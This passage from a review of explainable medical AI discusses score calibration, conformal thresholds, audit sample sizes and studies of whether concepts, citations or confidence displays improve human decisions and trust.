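| 0.9 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
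| 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The score is too high across its range, especially at the top. The average gap, weighted by the number of links, is 0.10. A designer could correct the score by showing 75% instead of 0.9 and then checking the correction on new links.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Of these 500 links, 270 are supported, so a program that gave every link a score of 0.54 would be perfectly calibrated on them. Its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which links to accept.

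Language models often give poorly calibrated probabilities. In Bouchacourt and Brison's activation test, 76% of MedGemma's answers were 0.1 or lower. On CURE, its average answer was 0.45 for texts where the feature was among the five strongest and 0.21 where it ranked 16th to 20th, although the feature was active in all of these texts. The scores were therefore informative only as a ranking. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it described only a small set of features as active on any text, whereas each feature was active in up to half of its test texts. Scores calibrated for one mixture of right and wrong links will be miscalibrated for another. Bouchacourt and Brison leave calibration to future work.

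### Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

A program usually has to accept or reject a link, and conformal prediction is one way to choose the score threshold. It requires only a labelled sample and a score that tends to be higher for supported links, even if that score isn't calibrated.

Suppose doctors have found 99 links that are unsupported. The hospital wants to accept no more than 10% of unsupported links in future. The program sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and uses the kth as the threshold:

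k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

Here n is the number of known unsupported links, α is the error rate the hospital will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. The program accepts a new link only if its score is above the 90th smallest score.

This works because a new unsupported link from the same source as the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability is 10%. Tied scores can only lower this probability.

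The 10% is an average over many possible samples of 99 links. For one sample, the true rate will usually lie between about 5% and 17%. A larger sample would narrow this range.

The guarantee also doesn't answer the doctor's question, which is how many of the *accepted* links are wrong. That depends on how many candidates were unsupported to begin with. Suppose the threshold accepts 80% of supported links and 10% of unsupported ones. For every 1,000 candidates:

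| Candidates that are unsupported | Wrong links accepted | Right links accepted | Share of accepted links that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 560 | 5% |
| 70% | 70 | 240 | 23% |
| 93% | 93 | 56 | 62% |

The last row uses the proportion in Yang and Lee's data, where the experts listed 1,398 of the 19,520 possible pairs of 122 diseases and 160 signs. A program that tested every pair with this threshold would accept more wrong links than right ones. A search that first narrows the candidates to plausible passages would do better, but a hospital needs to label a random sample of its own candidates to know which row applies.

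The guarantee fails if new links differ from the labelled ones. A designer might save time by creating the 99 unsupported links at random, for example by pairing "consolidation" with passages about hospital billing. Those links would get low scores, so the threshold would be low too. Wrong links that occur in practice, such as one from a child's film to a passage about adults, would then pass it far more than 10% of the time. A new embedding model would also change the scores, and so might a new collection of guidelines. The hospital would then need a new labelled sample.

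Even when 10% of unsupported links pass overall, the rate can also be much higher for rare concepts. Suppose 90% of unsupported links concern common concepts and 8% of those pass, while the other 10% concern rare concepts and 28% of those pass. The overall rate is still 10%. Separate thresholds for common and rare concepts would solve this, but each would need its own labelled links.

### How many links should a doctor check?

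After setting the threshold, the hospital should have doctors check some accepted links. Suppose they check 20 and find 18 right. The observed rate is 90%, but so small a sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate it:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 77% to 103%, but the share of correct links cannot exceed 100%. Checking 200 links and finding 180 right would narrow the Wilson interval to about 85% to 93%. If all 20 links in a small audit are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, using a one-sided 95% limit.

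The same calculation gives a range of about 74% to 97% for the five doctors in Bouchacourt and Brison's study, who were right on 27 of 30 passages. That range accounts only for chance variation in sampling and doesn't correct for taking the features from the best 60.

These intervals assume that the doctors chose the links at random and that an error in one link doesn't make an error in another more likely. Twenty links from the same film could all fail because of one misnamed concept, so they should not count as 20 separate tests.

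### Combining the three links

The explanation is only fully right if every link in its chain is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that audits find:

- the prediction depended on the named concept in 85% of explanations;
- the passage supports the claim about the concept in 70%;
- the sentence reports the passage correctly in 86%.

If the errors are independent, all three links are right in about 51% of explanations (0.85 × 0.70 × 0.86). Nearly half of the explanations would then contain at least one error, although each link's figure looks acceptable on its own.

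The errors may well not be independent. A vague concept name can produce both a poor passage and a confused sentence, which would concentrate the errors in fewer explanations and leave more of them fully right. But the share that is fully right can't exceed 70%, the rate for the weakest link. If the errors never overlapped, the error rates of 15%, 30% and 14% would add up to 59%, leaving 41% of explanations fully right. Without knowing how the errors are related, the hospital can say only that the figure lies between 41% and 70%, before accounting for the uncertainty of each audit.

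Auditors can avoid this problem by checking all three links in the same sample of explanations and counting how many explanations pass all three checks. This takes more work per explanation, and checking the concept requires access to the predictive model. The separate figures are still useful because they show where improvement would help. If the hospital raised the share of supporting passages from 70% to 100%, the total still could not exceed 85%, because better passages cannot correct mistakes about which concept the classifier used.

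### A record for each link

Ni and colleagues count confidence scores for retrieved citations as part of a reliable RAG system. But the published evaluations of CBM-RAG, HepDecide, NEURON and the arrhythmia detector give no error rate for the links from concepts or measurements to passages.

Yang and Lee's system is a partial example of how to report reliability. It logs the links it has checked, the general rules it has accepted and the counterexamples that led it to reject others. For example, it would reject the rule that every disease with ataxia, cerebellar atrophy and tremor also causes slurred speech if it found one disease with those three signs but no slurred speech. When a counterexample to an accepted rule turns up later, the system rechecks the link and logs any correction, but it doesn't fully withdraw the rule. An engineer can follow these decisions, but the log doesn't give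 the error rate for a link.

A fuller record could be stored beside each link and opened from the explanation. This invented example uses the earlier pneumonia film, with one link that passed and one that did not:

| Field | Consolidation | Clear lung fields |
|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the pneumonia total | +2.7 | −0.2 |
| Effect of setting the score to zero | Pneumonia falls from 68% to 21% | Pneumonia rises from 68% to 69% |
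| Test of the concept's name | Score agreed with a radiologist on 85 of 100 films (95% interval 77% to 91%) | Not tested |
| Claim | Consolidation is a common sign of pneumonia. | Few clear areas of lung suggest pneumonia. |
| Passage | Hospital guideline, section 3, with edition and exact text | No supporting document found |
| Verdict | Supported | Closest passage describes healthy lungs |
| Test of the passage | Entailment score 0.93; threshold 0.88, set from 99 unsupported links | Highest entailment score 0.41; same threshold |
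| Error rate | Doctors confirmed 18 of 20 accepted links (95% interval 70% to 97%) | The threshold rejects about 20% of supported links |
| Contrary evidence | Bleeding into the lung can look the same (same guideline) | Not searched |

The record separates evidence about the classifier from evidence about medicine. For example, the effect of setting a score to zero comes from rerunning the classifier, not from the guideline.

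"No supporting document found" is also a useful result. The language model should then report the concept's contribution without giving a medical reason for it. The claim may still be true, since the collection may lack the right document or the threshold may have rejected it. The result also doesn't mean that the classifier ignored the concept, whose contribution is still in the record.

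## Do people decide better with these explanations?

A record for each link can show a doctor how often such links are wrong, but it benefits her patients only if she makes better decisions with it. Researchers often measure something easier, such as whether she likes how the explanation reads, understands it well enough to predict that a lower consolidation score would change the label, or says she trusts the system. She can do all three and still accept a wrong label, and a persuasive explanation does the most harm when the classifier is wrong.

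Overall accuracy can hide that harm. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and gets 80 of 100 films right. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 70 of the 80 correct labels and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 78 of the correct labels but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones. She is right about 80 films both times, but with explanations she misses 8 more of the classifier's errors.

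### What do evaluations in healthcare measure?

In *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) reviewed systems whose agents carry out several steps and explain the result. They screened 1,042 records and found nine systems that met their criteria, including CBM-RAG. Five were proofs of concept, and researchers had tested the other four on benchmarks or existing data. None of the nine studies reported a prospective deployment in a clinic.

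All nine systems produced written explanations, and most linked them to retrieved sources. Only CBM-RAG and ADAM-1, a system for detecting Alzheimer's disease, also used concepts or feature attributions. According to Collaco and colleagues, most of the studies focused on performance and made qualitative claims about interpretability, without systematically testing whether the explanations were faithful, whether clinicians understood them or whether decisions improved.

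The review also repeats the original papers' claims without verifying them, as Collaco and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it credits CBM-RAG and another radiology system with gains on trust-related measures, although language models, not radiologists, rated CBM-RAG's reports. Studies outside the review have similar gaps. For instance, the 20 people who rated Bayer and colleagues' robot explanations judged only how the answers were presented.

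### Do displayed concepts improve decisions?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) measured people's decisions directly in two online experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified photographs of birds as one of two sparrow species. The model used six concepts in each experiment. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were partly a matter of opinion, while the bird concepts, such as "striped chest", were easier to see.

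Participants worked alone or with one of three kinds of support. Some saw only the model's label. Others also saw which of the six concepts the model had detected. A third group could switch those concepts on and off to see whether the label changed, much as a doctor can edit concept scores in CBM-RAG. Everyone classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right about eight of them and wrong about two. These are the percentages of correct classifications:

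| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy on the emails, but only the two with concepts did so on the sparrows. Neither group with concepts was significantly more accurate overall than the label-only group in either experiment. Someone who accepted every label would have scored 80%, so participants with concepts did only slightly better than the model alone.

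The best evidence that concepts help people catch errors comes from the emails that the model misclassified. Participants with fixed concepts judged 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for participants with only the label. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and did not appear in the sparrow experiment.

Support significantly improved accuracy on the sparrows only when the model was right. On the birds that the model classified correctly, accuracy was 74% without support and between 85% and 90% with it. On the birds that it misclassified, participants with editable concepts were right 60% of the time. Bogani and colleagues' overall scores imply about 69% without support, 55% with only the label and 50% with fixed concepts, though rounding could shift each of these estimates by up to 5 points. The differences on misclassified birds were not statistically significant,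 but they are what one would expect if people sometimes copied the model's mistakes.

Editing may have helped some participants. In the sparrow experiment, people changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. About a third of the group never changed anything. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). However, people who chose to edit may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding such participants from the email experiment made no comparable difference. Their argument isn't conclusive, since motivation may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

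Higher trust did not go with higher accuracy. Overall trust ratings were similar with all three kinds of support, but in both experiments, people who edited concepts agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the label. A designer aiming to maximise trust would count this lower agreement as a failure, even though the people who edited concepts were the most accurate in the sparrow experiment.

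Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, as the number of concept errors rose, participants who could not edit the concepts became less likely to follow correct labels, relative to those who could. The effect was small, and no display contained more than two errors.

In the sparrow experiment, 130 people in the group without support failed an attention check and only 85 remained in the analysis. Those 85 were probably unusually careful, so the comparison may understate the benefit of support.

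The participants were members of the public who saw concepts but no documents or written narratives. The experiments therefore did not test whether a fluent paragraph based on SHAP values would make a wrong prediction more convincing than six coloured boxes do. Bogani and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Furby and colleagues (2025) that included people with expertise in dermatology. That study had no expert group that worked without support or saw only the label, so it can't show what the concepts added.

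### Do bad citations raise trust too?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The chatbot did not use the cited pages to write its answers. A program searched the web for matching pages after each answer was finished, as in post-rationalization. For some participants, the program instead attached random pages found for other people's questions.

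Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations had no more effect than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see its web address only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same, so the difference in trust probably came from participants who had looked, and who may then have trusted later answers less as well.

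Ding and colleagues state that even random citations raised trust, but they directly compared uncited answers only with answers whose random citations people had checked. They found no benefit in that comparison, where the answers with checked citations had an average rating of 7.55, versus 7.73 for uncited answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment in which a representative sample of 4,927 US adults read AI-generated answers from Google's search engine on nine topics. Reference links raised trust, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. In separate analyses of each topic, the increase was significant for jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police and inflation policy, but not for healthcare or vaccines. The effect on medical explanations is therefore less certain than the overall result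 suggests.

The two experiments suggest that a reader's trust is poor evidence of a citation's quality, though neither tested whether citations led people to wrong decisions. A badly matched guideline could be harder to notice than a broken link, because a doctor who opened it would find a real document on the right disease.

### Do readers check the sources?

Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, call this risk "apparent transparency". An answer with sources can look evidence-based even if it takes a statement out of context or leaves out contrary findings. Their article is an ethics review without new data. Collaco and colleagues are similarly concerned that displaying retrieved evidence or intermediate reasoning doesn't ensure that anyone can verify the explanation.

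Defenders of citations can reply that a visible source at least lets a reader check, and there is some evidence that checking helps. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (not the group that invented TCAV) in which verifying sources made people better at judging when to rely on an AI system's answer, but did not eliminate overreliance.

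The benefit depends on people checking the sources, and in most of the available studies they rarely did. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study looked at a citation's address for about 10% of the answers that had one, and seeing an address is a much weaker check than reading the page. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people hovered over references or clicked on them less than 25% of the time on every platform tested. On ChatGPT, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

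The layout of sources makes some difference to how often people open them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared several ways of displaying sources and found that most participants never clicked through to the originals. Participants averaged 0.85 clicks when they had to expand a list to see the details, and 0.32 when a preview appeared under the mouse. A good preview may give readers what they need, so the lower figure isn't necessarily worse. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with an AI system that showed them an average of about 26 citations each. Those who had to click to reveal a source did so about four times.

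People also differ in how much they check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI system for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. Only 13% ignored the chatbot, its links and all outside sources. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US users of AI systems, 39 said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did. Most respondents therefore said they check sometimes, but they may not check the citation that is wrong.

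Checking also takes time. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes 22 people who used software tools to check claims in data-driven articles. Their sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict, including time spent reading and choosing claims. At that rate, a doctor would need four hours to check three citations in each of 20 reports. She could probably work much faster if the exact passage appeared beside the sentence it supports, especially if she already knew the subject. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues preferred excerpts for this reason.

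The reply also holds only for medical claims, since even a careful reading of the guideline can't show what the classifier used.

### Would a reliability figure beside each source help?

None of these experiments displayed a reliability figure beside each source. Warren and colleagues came closest, in an experiment with 5,151 US adults, but their figures rated the whole answer. Participants saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or nothing extra. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

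Participants who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 3.77 for answers marked high-confidence and 3.62 for those marked low-confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, though both effects were small. Participants trusted the medical answers less than the others, whichever indicator they saw.

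After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. A doctor reading an X-ray report usually doesn't know whether it is right, so she may act on her first impression.

Percentages were also easy to misread. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to.

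Li and Aral tested a different display, which coloured parts of an answer according to the AI system's certainty. The colouring lowered trust both when it marked only uncertain text and when it marked certain and uncertain text. They conclude that showing confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low, but no version marked only certain text, so the effect of showing high confidence alone remains unknown.

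A reliability figure beside each source would probably change a doctor's first impression slightly, even if the figure were wrong, though this is an inference from these studies and has not been tested. "90% reliable" would probably be misread in the same ways as a confidence percentage. "Doctors confirmed 18 of 20 links like this one" gives the actual count and shows how small the sample is. Even so, a doctor could misread a high figure beside the guideline passage as a high probability that the patient has pneumonia.
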